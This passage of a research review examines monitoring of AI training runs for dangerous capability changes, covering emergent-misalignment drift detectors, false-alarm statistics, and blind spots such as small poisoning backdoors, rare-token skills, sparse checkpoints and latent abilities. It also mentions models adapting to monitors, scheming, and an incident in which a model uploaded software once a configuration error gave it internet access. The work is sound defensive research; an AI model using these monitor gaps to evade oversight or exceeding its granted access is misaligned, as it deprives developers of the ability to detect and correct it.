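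Within each model, harmful training produced more drift than harmless training, so the size of the drift carries some information about harm. But no single threshold would work for all four models, because harmless training produced more drift in Llama, relative to the usual size of its activations, than harmful training did in any of the other three.

Longer training makes the size of a change an even less reliable sign of harm. The researchers trained models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a harmless general dataset of instructions and answers. An alarm based only on movement along the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Accounting for the number of training steps and adding a long harmless run to the calibration data reduced these false alarms to zero in three models and 2.8% in the fourth. The improved alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint in an equally long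 run on risky financial advice. A skill-agnostic monitor could use harmless runs in the same way, although this alarm also used labelled dangerous runs.

Even with this calibration, the seven-direction monitor had a median lead time of zero and gave advance warning in only four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it mainly as a lightweight way to decide when to run behavioural tests. It suits that purpose well, since all five of its false positives came in runs that later became dangerous.

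When calibrated on runs that began with a normal model, the monitor never raised an alarm on models that were misaligned from the start. After recalibration, with the danger line raised to 20% misaligned answers, it still missed 19% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 38% of safe ones. A likely reason is that the monitor measures movement away from the starting model, and a model that is already misaligned may not have much further to move.

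### From fine-tuning to pretraining

These experiments only partly support the fourth premise. Harmful fine-tuning often leaves a trace large enough to detect with general statistics, but harmless training can leave a trace of similar size. The most accurate method for separating them used labelled examples of dangerous runs and directions that people had chosen for their relevance to safety. A skill-agnostic monitor can detect that a model has changed, but developers would usually have to inspect the change to find out whether it is harmful.

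Fine-tuning is also an easier setting than pretraining. It starts from a working model that researchers can use as a reference, and the experiments teach that model one narrow thing. Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches many things at once, so a harmful change would be much harder to distinguish from the rest. LoRA makes the task easier still by limiting how the weights can change. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the drift levelled off within 10 steps rather than about 60, and the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints at its old threshold.

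A deeper problem is that fine-tuning may mostly activate something that pretraining has built, as the work on persona vectors suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that fine-tuning a Qwen model on each of four unrelated kinds of bad data used the same small set of directions, which were present before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model's activations produced misalignment of up to 45.4% without any fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

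If the malicious character formed during pretraining, the experiments show that monitors can detect a model starting to use it. They provide no evidence on whether a monitor would have detected the character as it formed, which is closer to the case that skill-agnostic monitoring is meant for.

The safety-related directions would be hard to use that early anyway, because researchers can compute them only for a model that follows instructions. Directions taken from a later checkpoint might not fit an earlier one, because activation monitors depend on how a specific checkpoint represents information (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, 2026). Training loss and the overall size of the weight change are available from the first step, but they were the two least sensitive signals in Nghiem and colleagues' table.

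## How many false alarms would such a monitor raise?

A skill-agnostic monitor meant to catch dangers can raise two kinds of false alarm. Random variation can push a statistic past its threshold when the network's learning has not changed, or the learning can change in a harmless way. Developers can make the first kind rarer by raising the threshold or averaging more measurements. Averaging does not prevent the second kind, and a more sensitive detector will find more harmless changes.

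Nobody seems to have published a false-alarm rate for a skill-agnostic monitor on a large training run, but developers' reports on their own runs show how often ordinary events disturb training.

### Ordinary causes of sudden change

The learning rate sets the size of each gradient step, and most developers lower it on a schedule during training. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked the relative strengths of the main directions in each weight matrix and measured how much they changed from step to step. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, this measure shifted abruptly at steps 10,200 and 15,300, when the schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth. Their analysis of a simplified transformer suggests that this happens because, after the early phase of training, the change per step has an upper limit proportional to the learning rate.

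A new data mixture can have a similar effect. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, reports that the loss fell sharply when the share of high-quality data was raised to 30% for the last tenth of pretraining. It attributes the drop to the data, but the learning rate was also being lowered to zero at the time. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil model, reports a similar drop that coincided with a falling learning rate, a new data mixture and a doubling of the text length, and notes that the curve cannot show how much each contributed. The loss can also change abruptly at the start of fine-tuning. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a large jump in the first few steps, after which the loss fell below its starting level.

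Developers know when these changes will happen, so they could ignore alarms around those times, but they might then miss something dangerous that the model learns from the new data.

Loss spikes, in which the loss suddenly rises and usually recovers, occur at irregular intervals. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM had roughly 20 spikes. Its engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each one and skipped the data that had triggered it. Spikes can continue late into training. In six of the *K2-Horizon* (2026) runs, which kept the learning rate at its peak for most of training, 33% to 57% of spike episodes came after the first 40% of the run. The gradient norm gave useful warning only in the last ten steps before a spike.

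Most spikes appear to be harmless. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a pair of models for biology, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found almost the same loss on held-out data. But that comparison would not reveal a change in a narrow skill or a tendency. In controlled experiments on a transformer, *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found some spikes after which the model did better on new examples, some after which it did worse, and some from which it never recovered. A rule that ignored every spike would therefore miss some real changes.

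The optimiser, the software that turns gradients into weight changes, can also disturb training. Adam, for example, scales its steps using a running average of past squared gradients. When developers increase the batch size and the learning rate together, this average is out of date for a few steps, so the steps are too large and the loss spikes. A faulty restart can be harder to notice. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) restarted training with out-of-date optimiser records for half of a model's layers. The loss changed by less than 0.0001 at the restart, but after 2,500 more steps the models were slightly and consistently worse than the controls.

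Hardware faults can produce wrong calculations without any error message. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) tested this on machines that a data centre had flagged as unhealthy. In pretraining, the loss stayed close to normal while the weights drifted away from those of a model trained on healthy hardware. In fine-tuning, some of the machines caused loss spikes, and a few of these ruined the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) also found that such faults can leave the loss curve looking normal or make training collapse. A monitor that tracks weights might therefore raise an alarm because of a faulty chip even when the loss curve looks normal. Engineers would probably welcome that alarm, even though it has nothing to do with dangerous capabilities.

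### Noise and the CUSUM rule

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the well-developed statistical theory of how to detect a change quickly without too many false alarms. The simplest rule compares each new measurement with a threshold. It does not use earlier measurements, although ten slightly high ones in a row can be stronger evidence of a change than a single very high one. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence across measurements.

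Suppose a statistic normally varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer wants to detect a rise of δ in its average. For each measurement *x*, the evidence for a change is the logarithm of how much more probable *x* would be after the change than before it. If the variation follows a bell curve, this is δ*x* − δ²/2. CUSUM keeps a running total, *W*:

new *W* = max(0, old *W* + δ*x* − δ²/2)

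The monitor raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold. If δ is 1 and the first four measurements are 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and −0.6, *W* starts at 0 and then takes the values 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 0.2. Because *W* cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period does not delay detection of a later change.

Before the change, each measurement pushes the total down by δ²/2 on average, and afterwards each one pushes it up by the same amount. Let γ be the mean time between false alarms. A threshold of ln γ is high enough to guarantee it, and climbing that far at δ²/2 per measurement takes about

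delay ≈ 2 ln γ / δ²

If the developer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 checkpoints, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 18 checkpoints to detect. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,840, because a shift one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as long to detect.

The formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and for small shifts it greatly overstates the delay. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated the delays numerically for γ = 10,000:

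| Shift (standard deviations) | Delay from the formula | Calculated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 1,842 | 605 |
| 0.01 | 184,207 | 5,637 |

The difference arises mainly because a threshold of ln 10,000, or 9.2, is stricter than necessary. For a shift of 0.1, 3.9 is enough.

Even the calculated delays are long for a real training run. A public Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation would take about a tenth of the run, and detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would take about four times as many checkpoints as the run has. More frequent measurements would help, but less than one might expect, because closely spaced measurements tend to share the same random fluctuations.

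A monitor that tracks more statistics also raises more false alarms. If it tracked 1,000 independent statistics, each giving a false alarm once per 10,000 checkpoints, it would raise one about every 10 checkpoints, or 15 in a Pythia run. To return to one per 10,000 checkpoints overall, the developer would have to set γ to 10 million for each statistic. By the formula, this raises the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation only from 18 checkpoints to 32, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. False alarms from noise are therefore manageable when the changes to be detected are large.

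A bigger difficulty is that the basic theory assumes independent measurements with a stable distribution before the change, but training statistics have trends. With δ set to 1, the CUSUM total starts to climb on average once the statistic has drifted by half a standard deviation. If healthy training moves the statistic by 0.01 standard deviations per checkpoint, that happens after 50 checkpoints, and a false alarm is then almost certain eventually. Xie and colleagues describe versions of CUSUM for data whose distribution changes over time, but these require a model of normal data at each point.

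The estimated time of a change also depends on the method, even when the whole run is available. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a language model for 30,800 steps and tracked how strongly it preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They located the main change for each type of grammatical rule with a retrospective form of CUSUM and with a method that looks for any change in the distribution. For nine types that the model got right only late in training, CUSUM put the change at step 20,367 on average, and the other method at step 6,994.

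### When dangerous changes are rare

Even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if nearly all boundaries are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run has 1,000 stage boundaries, 2 of them dangerous, and that the monitor flags 90% of the dangerous boundaries and 5% of the harmless ones. On average it will raise about 52 alarms, of which only 1.8, or under 4%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.18%. Even at the 2% false-positive rate that Nghiem and colleagues measured for their seven-trait monitor, it would raise about 20 false alarms and 1.8 real ones.

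Such a monitor could still be useful. It would cut the number of boundaries to investigate from 1,000 to 52, and each flagged boundary would be about 17 times as likely to be dangerous as an average one. Whether this is good enough depends on how much work each investigation takes. Investigators might also stop taking alarms seriously after the first 20, since there is a more than 40% chance that they would find nothing in any of them.

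Nobody knows the true numbers of boundaries and dangers, so the example shows only how strongly the result depends on them.

### False alarms in grokking experiments

Grokking is a convenient test because researchers can compare networks that grok with similar ones that don't. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, recorded the probabilities that a small transformer gave to the correct answers on 100 fixed examples. They fitted a simple linear model to how the spread of these probabilities changed over a short window of training. A large error means that the network has stopped changing in a simple, predictable way. They then tested several alarm rules on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not:

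| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | Other runs that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times its baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| Error above 10 times its baseline in two windows running | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| Error above 20 times its baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

Ranking the runs by the error worked well, with an AUROC of about 93%, so part of the problem is choosing a threshold. The researchers fixed their main rule, which used two windows, before the test, as a developer would have to do in live monitoring. On another set of random seeds, the same rule detected none of the runs that grokked.

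Some signs of grokking also appear in networks that never grok. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) took the standard task of adding two numbers modulo 97 and changed only how they divided the examples between training and testing. They kept each sum and its mirror image, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, on the same side of the split. The training set was as large as before, but the network did not grok with any of ten random seeds. Its training loss still had the sharp spikes that earlier researchers had linked to grokking, and its weights showed weak traces of the wave-like patterns that networks use to solve the task after grokking. A monitor that relied on either sign could therefore have raised a false alarm.

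Other results are more encouraging. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) describes an indicator that separated networks that would grok from those that would not 100 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) in advance. However, the researchers aligned the runs by when each one grokked. When they averaged the runs by ordinary training time instead, the crossing that signaled grokking disappeared, because networks of different sizes grokked at very different times. A live monitor would have only ordinary training time, though it could still follow the indicator in a single run.

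### Howe's blocked runs

Howe made the most systematic attempt to measure false alarms. The study began with 466 grokking runs, in which small networks learned to do modular arithmetic or recognize handwritten digits. In some runs, changes to the training recipe shifted the time of grokking by up to a factor of 100. Howe pre-registered predictions and criteria for failure, writing them down before collecting the data to test them, and reported the failures.

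A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new random seeds with a familiar recipe, and it raised no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. It did badly when the recipe changed. One of its inputs was the overall size of the weights, which helped prevent false alarms in ordinary training. Some new recipes held the weights at a size at which ordinary networks never generalise, so the forecaster gave no warning before these networks grokked. A simpler probe still gave thousands of steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms on runs that resembled those about to grok. Developers of large models often change their recipes, so a monitor tuned to avoid false alarms on the last model could miss changes in the next.

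Howe fixed the problem by combining the simple probe with a range of weight sizes from earlier work on how grokking happens. The combination still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the new recipes, but it required knowing the mechanism behind grokking. On one set of modular arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%. Some networks in that set that never generalised showed more signs of progress than successful networks did just before generalising.

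The most important result for skill-agnostic monitoring comes from a "label-free" probe, which used the spectrum of a network's internal measurements and no information about the right answers. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in the pre-registered confirmation it raised false alarms on new runs that could not grok. Howe examined individual runs and found that the probe was responding mainly to the altered training recipes. If a change to the recipe shifts a statistic early and also delays grokking, an alarm about the change will look like a very early warning of grokking. This failure is a reason to distrust long lead times from studies without suitable controls, though one failed probe does not rule out the whole approach.

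For language models, Howe deliberately built such controls, called blocked runs, in which a given capability cannot form. Some used text without any repetition, so the model had no reason to learn to copy. Others used a one-layer model, which cannot form an induction head. The alarm went off when a previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit, scored above 0.10. There were no false alarms in the first ten runs without repetition, where the highest scores were between 0.036 and 0.061, or in the five one-layer runs.

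Howe then designed an artificial language to defeat this rule. In the first language, the current token was enough to predict the next one, so a previous-token head was useful only for copying. In the new language, the token before the current one mattered too, so such a head was useful even without repetition. The rule raised an alarm in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. The heads had formed, so the alarms came from a real but harmless change, not from noise. Real text probably resembles the new language in this respect, since two words usually predict the next one better than one word.

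A stricter rule raised no false alarms in either language. It required both a previous-token head and a small improvement on repeated text at the same checkpoint. In the trap language, it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps and ranked ten successful runs in the exact order in which they learned to copy. However, both signals are specific to copying, so the rule is not skill-agnostic.

Howe reports no false alarms from correctly designed rules across 33 blocked runs. This is good evidence, but 33 runs are too few to show that the rate is close to zero. If the true rate were 8%, 33 independent runs would still have about a 6% chance of producing no false alarms. The work also has a single author, who tested one language-model capability in small models trained on artificial languages. Howe kept the pre-registrations in a personal public repository rather than with an outside body.

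Blocked runs would also have to be interpreted differently for a skill-agnostic monitor, because a model that can't learn to copy still learns many other things, some of which the monitor should detect. Comparing blocked and ordinary runs could show which alarms come from copying, but not which of the rest are false. Developers also can't block a danger they haven't identified. Howe still considers a library of blocked runs the most practical idea for large developers to take from the study. It would at least let them measure how often a monitor mistakes ordinary learning for a known capability.

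### What does a normal run look like?

A developer could reduce false alarms by comparing each run with earlier healthy ones. This works only if healthy runs resemble each other, and for individual skills they often don't. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten runs per size that differed only in random seed. The ability to continue one repeated sequence appeared at widely varying times. Some runs of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs did at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also tended to learn it earlier.

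*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a similar split in models trained on addition and then tested on longer numbers than those in their training data. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did poorly, with few in between. Both outcomes are normal for such a model, so a sudden improvement in one run but not another need not mean that anything has gone wrong.

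General statistics vary less from seed to seed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) produced most of these runs and divided them into stages using the hidden Markov method of Hu, Chen and colleagues. In the 160-million-parameter model, the first boundary came at about step 2,000 with every seed, and the second came around step 18,000, with a standard deviation of 800 steps. A monitor could flag a boundary that fell far outside that range.

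The largest model was much less predictable. Its second boundary came at step 35,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 24,100, even with two unusual runs excluded. A monitor that accepted anything within two standard deviations as normal would allow the boundary to fall anywhere in the first 83,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A developer who trains a leading model only once has no runs with other seeds to compare it with.

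Smaller models might provide a substitute. Van der Wal and colleagues could recognise the two unusual runs using stages learned from models with as few as 31 million parameters. Those two runs had loss spikes and finished with worse scores than the others, and their sequence of stages departed from the usual pattern long before their scores fell. But the team tested this on only ten runs of the large model, and needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict reliably how well a run would turn out.

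## What would such a monitor miss?

Raising an alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes a monitor miss more real changes. A monitor would miss some dangerous capabilities at almost any threshold, because they develop too gradually, change too little of the network or affect only inputs that nobody is measuring. Others may not appear until after training has ended.

### Gradual learning

A monitor designed to detect sudden changes will tend to miss a skill that a model learns steadily. How much this matters depends on how much of a language model's learning is abrupt, and nobody seems to have measured that share.

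There is good evidence that abrupt changes are common. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked the losses on a million tokens through five pretraining runs. The loss on an individual token often rose or fell suddenly, and did so with surprising consistency from run to run. However, they describe later training as a gradual refinement of predictions about rarer phrases. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* reports a clearer pattern on an artificial task with one correct answer per question. The model's predictions for a token stayed close to guesses for a while, then became accurate within a short interval. Tokens learned late in training improved about as sharply as those learned early.

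A smooth average can also mask abrupt changes in whole skills. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested one model at 20 checkpoints. The model's accuracy rose on 164 families of tasks, sometimes jumping from failure to high accuracy, although the average curve suggested steady progress. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues stopped BERT from forming its usual grammatical attention pattern, the model went through a series of breakthroughs in using contexts of different lengths while its overall loss fell smoothly.

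All of these are changes in a model's outputs, which may be sudden even when the mechanism behind them forms smoothly. Grokking is one example, and even induction heads may be another. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became more like induction heads. The heads' effects were mostly additive, and the sharp change came from their total. A monitor that examined each head separately might have found no boundary.

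A model's internals can also change before its performance does. Barez and colleagues cite research on how models learn facts, in which the attention circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was on a plateau, before it improved rapidly. A monitor that measured only losses might have detected nothing during the plateau, when a warning would have been most useful.

### Jumps that come from the metric

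Some apparent jumps depend on how researchers score a model's answers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many such abilities only seem to appear suddenly, because all-or-nothing scoring hides earlier progress.

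If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets all *L* tokens right with probability *p*^*L*. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls linearly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the model ranked the correct option first. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size rather than suddenly. With more test data, they also found that even the smaller models did better than chance.

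Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 might have only one wrong token although it is off by 7,000. They also review later studies, with mixed results:

- Du and colleagues followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. Scores on some exam-style benchmarks stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a particular value, then rose sharply. Continuous metrics showed the jump too.
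- Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. Whether a model learned the biographies changed abruptly with its size and with their share of the data, even when the researchers measured the loss.
- Sun and Wang analysed two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 open models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

Sun and Wang's result is weaker evidence against sudden learning than it seems. If different models gain an ability at different sizes, a curve fitted to thousands of them will be smooth even if each model gained it suddenly.

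*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* suggests how both sides could be partly right. The researchers reset the last layers of a small Qwen model in 80 random ways and continued its training with some multiple-choice questions in the data. With the right share of questions, some copies learned the required answer format and others did not. The results still fell into separate groups with a continuous loss. In similar experiments on addition, the chance of success rose gradually with model size, although a single series of models could show a sudden jump.

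*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked for jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use. It found that the jumps coincided, which is hard to explain by the choice of any one metric. On balance, the choice of metric explains some sudden jumps but not all.

A jump that comes only from the metric is difficult for a monitor because the consequences can still be sudden. Many harmful tasks are all-or-nothing, like an exact-match test. If an attack takes 50 steps and every step must work, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing the attack from 8% to 61%. If each step depended on one token, the loss on that token would fall by only about 0.04 nats. The network might have no stage boundary near the point where the attack became practical.

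The best remedy is to test models on a fixed schedule, whether or not an alarm has gone off. The tests should score partial progress as well as complete success, because steady progress is easier to extrapolate than a sudden jump. But this is targeted monitoring, so it helps only with dangers that somebody has thought to test for.

### Small changes

A dangerous behaviour may come from very little of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could implant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoored models wrote gibberish when they encountered a trigger and otherwise behaved normally. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

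For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Even if learning the backdoor lowered the loss on each of those tokens by 5 nats, the average loss over the dataset would fall by 0.000008 nats. Because the number of documents needed to implant the backdoor stays nearly constant, their share of the data shrinks as datasets grow, and so does any effect on the average loss.

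The change in the weights can be small too, as the rank-one experiments on emergent misalignment showed. A monitor that adds up changes over the whole network could easily miss a change confined to a single matrix.

More detailed measurements should help. Methods such as POLCA, which look for hidden breakthroughs in groups of examples, could in principle find a small group of documents that a model learns in an unusual way, but only if the monitoring set included some of those documents. Zhong and Raghunathan's comparison of weights detected most backdoors in fine-tuned models once somebody used the trigger. In pretraining, the backdoor would have to stand out from everything else the model learned between two checkpoints.

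Developers could at least measure this weakness by planting a harmless backdoor in a test run and checking whether the monitor detects it, without telling its operators what to look for. Souly and colleagues also found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but the rate varied between experiments, so developers can't rely on it.

### Unwatched data

A monitor that measures losses on a fixed set of examples misses any change that doesn't affect those losses. *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer) compares this to a problem in quantum chemistry. An exact description of a molecule's electrons can require infinitely many mathematical functions, so chemists approximate it with a limited selection called a basis set. With the wrong basis set, a calculation can completely miss that a chemical bond has broken, because no combination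 of the chosen functions can represent the change.

The examples in a monitoring set play a similar role. Hennick and Corlouer argue that the choice of examples matters for any interpretable method of detecting transitions, including their own. Small random samples work well in the standard experiments because the data are simple, but Hennick and Corlouer expect larger models to need more carefully chosen examples.

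If a skill affects one token in 10,000, a random monitoring set of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing none of the affected tokens. Having one or two would not help much either, because the covariance method relies on many losses moving together. Suppose a group of losses moves together, the rest fluctuate independently, and all fluctuate by the same amount. By a standard result about random matrices, the group's eigenvalue then stands out from the noise only if the group contains more than about √(*N*/*T*) tokens, where *N* is the size of the monitoring set and *T* is the number of recordings.

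With 50 recordings, detecting this skill would take about 2 million random tokens, roughly the number in one Pythia training step. A skill ten times rarer would take 100 times as many tokens. Random sampling is therefore practical for moderately rare skills but not for very rare ones.

Developers can do better by choosing examples deliberately. They might include more computer code, chemistry and records of models using tools, or situations where a model could gain by deceiving its user. But this requires some idea of where a danger would show up. A developer worried about scheming, for instance, might add examples that involve recognising a test or pursuing a hidden goal, but could not know whether these examples covered every form scheming could take.

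Such a monitor is skill-agnostic only to a degree, because someone still has to choose inputs that would reveal the skill, even without naming it in advance. Statistics computed from the weights alone avoid this choice, but the overall size of the weight change was the least sensitive signal in Nghiem and colleagues' comparison. A reasonable compromise is to combine weight statistics with a broad monitoring set and replace part of that set regularly. A model might also adapt to being monitored, which is another reason to vary the examples.

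### Gaps between checkpoints

Even a change that affects the monitoring set can be hard to detect in time if the measurements are too far apart. Howe examined public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open language models. After 1 billion tokens, a previous-token head had formed, but the model did not yet benefit from repeated text. At the next checkpoint Howe examined, after 21 billion tokens, the model could copy, but the two checkpoints could not show when the ability had appeared between them or how suddenly.

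Other skills develop just as early. According to *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model went from near chance to above 90% on a grammar test between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, uses checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart. At that spacing, the whole improvement in grammar could fall between two checkpoints.

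Researchers often space checkpoints closely at the start of training and further apart later, as Manna and colleagues did, because storing the weights at every step would take too much space. This suits research on early learning, but an unforeseen danger may well appear late. Wide spacing also delays alarms, because a rule such as CUSUM needs a certain number of measurements to detect a change. Doubling the time between measurements therefore roughly doubles the delay.

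This is probably the easiest blind spot to fix, at least for a developer monitoring its own run, because the monitor doesn't have to save the weights for each measurement. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, whereas 10,000 losses at four bytes each take up 40 kilobytes. The developer could measure and record losses often, and keep only the last few checkpoints so that investigators can examine the model from just before an alarm. Outside researchers would still depend on whatever checkpoints the developer publishes.

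### Latent ability

A model may be close to having an ability long before it can use it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving each of several 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 checkpoints 500 steps of reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems, rewarding correct answers, and measuring how much it improved.

After extra training, a checkpoint from early in pretraining, at 34 billion tokens, gained only 0.4 percentage points on average. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining, at about 3.9 trillion tokens, started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points, with runs finishing between 61.5% and 90.5%. Test scores from before the extra training did not reveal this kind of difference. Two other checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

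If the skill had been dangerous, it would be hard to say whether the dangerous step was the long pretraining or the short final training. The final training produced the behaviour, but the same training had almost no effect on the early checkpoint, so pretraining must have supplied most of what the model needed. If a developer keeps its weights private, the final training is the step to control, because nobody else can carry it out. Pretraining matters more if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone with modest resources could then do the final training.

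The push should be fairly easy to detect, since it changes behaviour a lot and starts from a known model, although 500 steps leave little time to react. The build-up is harder to detect. Nobody has reported running a skill-agnostic monitor on these checkpoints, and there may have been no distinct event to find. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), small models far along in general training needed only 0.15–1.35% as many tokens to reach a target as models starting from scratch. If general progress makes many skills easier to learn at once, a dangerous skill can come within reach without a distinct transition of its own.

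Developers can use Mao and colleagues' method to look for latent abilities by briefly training a copy of a checkpoint on a dangerous task and seeing how well it performs. Barez and colleagues describe a related approach in which researchers fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether the ability would appear in larger ones. The predictions worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute.

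Mao and colleagues also tried giving rewards at random, which requires no known correct answers. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained only 4.3 points on average. A checkpoint from early in the next stage of training, which used a more selective mixture of data, gained 26.8 points, mostly because four of its eight runs improved dramatically. However, the effect was unstable, and some later checkpoints got worse on average. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that random rewards may only teach a model to produce correct answers more reliably, without deepening its knowledge. That distinction matters little for safety if the answers are dangerous.

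A test for latent ability that uses random rewards would not be skill-agnostic, because someone would still have to tell the model what the dangerous task is. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run ever scored above 23%.

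### New combinations after training

A training monitor cannot detect a change that happens without training. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues tested four families of language models on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than chance on all but two tasks. Adding examples could reveal an ability without changing any weights. Berti and colleagues point out that newer models often manage without examples. But people keep finding new ways to use models, including giving them tools and having several work together.

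A change in a model's surroundings can make new actions possible without any change to its weights. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 could already write and upload software, and a configuration mistake made the upload possible by giving it access to the internet.

A model with 100 separate skills has 4,950 possible pairs of skills and 161,700 possible groups of three. A monitor could flag all 100 skills as they formed, and investigators could correctly judge each one harmless, without anyone noticing a dangerous combination.

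Developers can reduce this risk by testing the complete system, with its tools and instructions, and repeating the tests whenever they add a tool or change how the model works with other models. They can also monitor the model in use. Training records could help testers decide which combinations to try first, if someone had identified which skill formed at each boundary.

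## What does it take to interpret a flagged boundary?

Suppose that a monitor tracking 10,000 token losses raises an alarm at step 70,000, about halfway through a pretraining run. The developer has one checkpoint from shortly before the alarm and one from shortly after it. Investigators know roughly when something changed but not what. They could work through six steps:

1. Check whether the alarm recurs with a different monitoring set.
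2. Rule out a change in the training recipe.
3. Find which examples changed.
4. Find which components of the network changed.
5. Form a hypothesis about the new behaviour.
6. Test the hypothesis by experiment.

Tools exist for each of the six steps, but nobody seems to have published a case in which a team took an unexplained alarm through all of them during a live training run. Researchers developed many of the tools to compare a base model with a fine-tuned version, and they usually knew what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

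Interpretation also has to be fast. A monitor that raised 52 alarms in a 90-day run, as in the earlier illustration, would average more than one every two days, so software would have to handle most of the early steps.

### Is the alarm real?

The check in step 1 takes little effort if the developer has recorded losses on a second monitoring set since the start of the run. If the losses on both sets trigger the alarm, the choice of examples probably didn't cause it. A loss spike or a faulty chip still could have, because both sets of losses come from the same weights.

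If the alarm occurs only on the original set, the change may still be real but narrow. When a skill affects one token in 2,000, a random set of 10,000 tokens contains five affected tokens on average, but about one set in eight contains two or fewer. Before dismissing the alarm, investigators should try a third set of texts similar to those where the change was largest.

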